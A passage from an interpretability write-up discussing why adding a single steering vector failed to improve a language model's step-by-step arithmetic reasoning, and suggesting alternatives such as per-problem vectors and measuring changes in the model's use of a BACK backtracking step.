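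If the optimised vector had worked, the probe and the mean difference would have failed because they pointed the wrong way. Its failure suggests that adding any single vector may be the wrong kind of intervention here. A signal that the reasoning has gone wrong doesn't specify the correct next step, which differs from problem to problem, while the added vector stays the same. Suppose the next step should be addition on half the problems and multiplication on the other half. A vector that raises the log-odds of addition by 1 helps the first half exactly as much as it hurts the second.

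The control vector's failure doesn't rule out every additive vector, however. Nwadike and colleagues optimised the vector on solutions the model had already written, and only to make the final expression correct. In the steering test, the model wrote the rest of the solution afresh after they added the vector. A vector trained to correct the last line after bad reasoning need not improve the reasoning. One trained on freshly written solutions, or chosen separately for each problem, might do better.

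Accuracy may also be the wrong output to measure. If the model uses its estimate of whether the target is reachable, the most direct effect of steering that estimate towards "unreachable" should be that the model writes BACK more often. The researchers did count how often steering changed the use of BACK, and the results varied by vector, layer and position. However, they were looking for signs of better reasoning and did not set out to test this prediction.
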